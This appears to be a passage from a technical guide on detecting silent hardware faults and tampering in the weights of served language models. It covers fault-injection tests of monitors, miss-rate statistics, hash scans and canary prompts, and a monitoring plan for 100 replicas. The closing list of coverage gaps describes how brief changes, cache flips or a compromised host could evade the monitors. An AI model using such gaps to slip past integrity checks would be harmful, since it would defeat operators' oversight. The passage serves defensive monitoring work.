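| Part of the model | Every layer and expert, the router, embeddings, scales and normalization weights | Data that the monitor never reads |
| Number of flips | One, several in one block, 50 spread out, a 32-bit burst, a whole tensor | Changes that cancel out, or software that fails when many alarms arrive together |
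| Timing | Just after a scan has read the block, during heavy traffic, while weights are loading | Delays and missed scans |
| Duration | Permanent, or reversed after a set time | Changes that fall between scans |

Software writes don't trigger the error counters, so the operator should test the counter alarm by feeding false readings to the monitor and confirming that the alarm reaches staff.

The more trials the monitor passes without a miss, the lower the miss rate the operator can claim. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, which is about 3/n. If 3,000 random trials produce no misses, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. One miss would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

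This limit applies only to faults like the ones injected. In a model with 8 billion bf16 weights, a miss rate of 0.1% would still leave 128 million undetected single-bit flips for an attacker to choose from. Random trials also provide little information about rare types of fault. Only about 188 of 3,000 flips would hit the top exponent bit, so the limit for that bit alone would be 1.6%. A router with less than 0.1% of the weights would receive about three flips at most.

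The operator should therefore run separate trials for each important type of fault. *TreeFI* (2026) takes a related approach to measuring how faults affect a model, grouping possible faults by the size of the values they would change. It needs fewer injections for the same confidence and margin of error. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, the researchers also injected every possible fault to check the sampled estimates, which were within the target of one percentage point. Those tests changed intermediate values rather than weights, so an operator would need to test the method on weight faults before relying on it here.

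A hash scanner needs a different test because its most likely weakness is a block that it never reads. If it skips one of 10,000 blocks, there is only a 26% chance that any of 3,000 random bit flips will land in that block. Flipping one bit in every block finds any skipped block in a single pass, since a working scanner should report all 10,000 as changed.

A test needs many trials if the tester later reverses each change. If scans run every ten minutes and each change lasts two minutes, the scanner should catch about 20% of the changes. In 200 trials at random times, it should catch about 40, and normally between 29 and 51. A much lower number suggests that scans are late or missing.

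The operator must also count false alarms on clean replicas. A fleet of 100 replicas, each scanned every ten minutes, undergoes 432,000 scans in 30 days. The operator would need about three months without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the fleet averages less than one a month.

Injected faults only approximate real ones. Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis system, SDCHunter, caught 91% of injected faults and all the GPUs confirmed to be defective. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because defective GPUs that nobody had identified could not be counted as misses. An operator that withdraws a defective chip should keep it for testing the monitor, since it is a more realistic test than any injected error.

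### A plan for 100 replicas

The following plan is for a company that owns its machines, trusts the software on them and keeps error correction on. We assume each replica uses eight GPUs, runs a dense model with 70 billion bf16 weights and answers 20 requests a second. An asterisk marks other assumed figures.

| Check | How often | Share of fleet capacity | Delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
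| Hardware error counters | Every 30 seconds | Almost none* | About 30 seconds |
| Hash of all weights, scales, embeddings and normalization weights | Every 10 minutes | 0.45%* | Up to 10 minutes |
| 1,000-token test vector | Every 5 minutes | 0.23%* | 5 minutes for a constant fault; 19 hours for a 99% chance of catching one that appears in 1 test out of 50 |
| Tests for malformed text | Every answer | Almost none* | Minutes for severe damage |
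| 20 canary prompts per replica | Hourly | 0.03% | About 2 hours if every answer is wrong; 19 hours for a fall from 80% to 70% |
| Recomputation of 0.1% of answers on one extra replica | Continuous | 1% | About 3 minutes on average if each attempt has a 30% chance* of exposing the fault |
| Hardware diagnostics and replay of saved requests | One hour a month for each replica | 0.14% | Up to a month |
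| Fault injection on one isolated replica | Two hours a week | 0.01% | Up to a week for a broken monitor |

The total is about 1.9% of capacity, or roughly two replicas. More than half of that is the extra replica for recomputation, so a company with a small budget could omit that replica and rely on the test vector to detect faulty arithmetic. The hashing figure is based on ModelShield's speed, so it is probably too high for newer hardware.

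Staff should expect a few alarms a month. At the rate in Meta's training run, 800 GPUs would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 days. The canary prompts should add less than one false alarm every two months. Recomputation would flag about 72 healthy answers an hour at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the follow-up recomputation has to be automatic.

Some faults remain uncovered.

- A chip that goes wrong extremely rarely, or whose errors are small enough to pass for rounding, could stay in service for months. By Meta's estimate of one defective device in a thousand, the fleet has about an even chance of containing at least one chip that produces silent errors, though not necessarily one this hard to catch.
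- A conversion error that passed the release evaluations would be in every replica and in the trusted record.
- A bit flip in cached attention data would escape the weight scan, unless the company also hashes the cache.
- A change that lasts 50 milliseconds has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of coinciding with the scan's reading of that block.
- An attacker who controls a host could falsify the hashes and counters, so a company that can't trust its hosts would also need a protected scanner.
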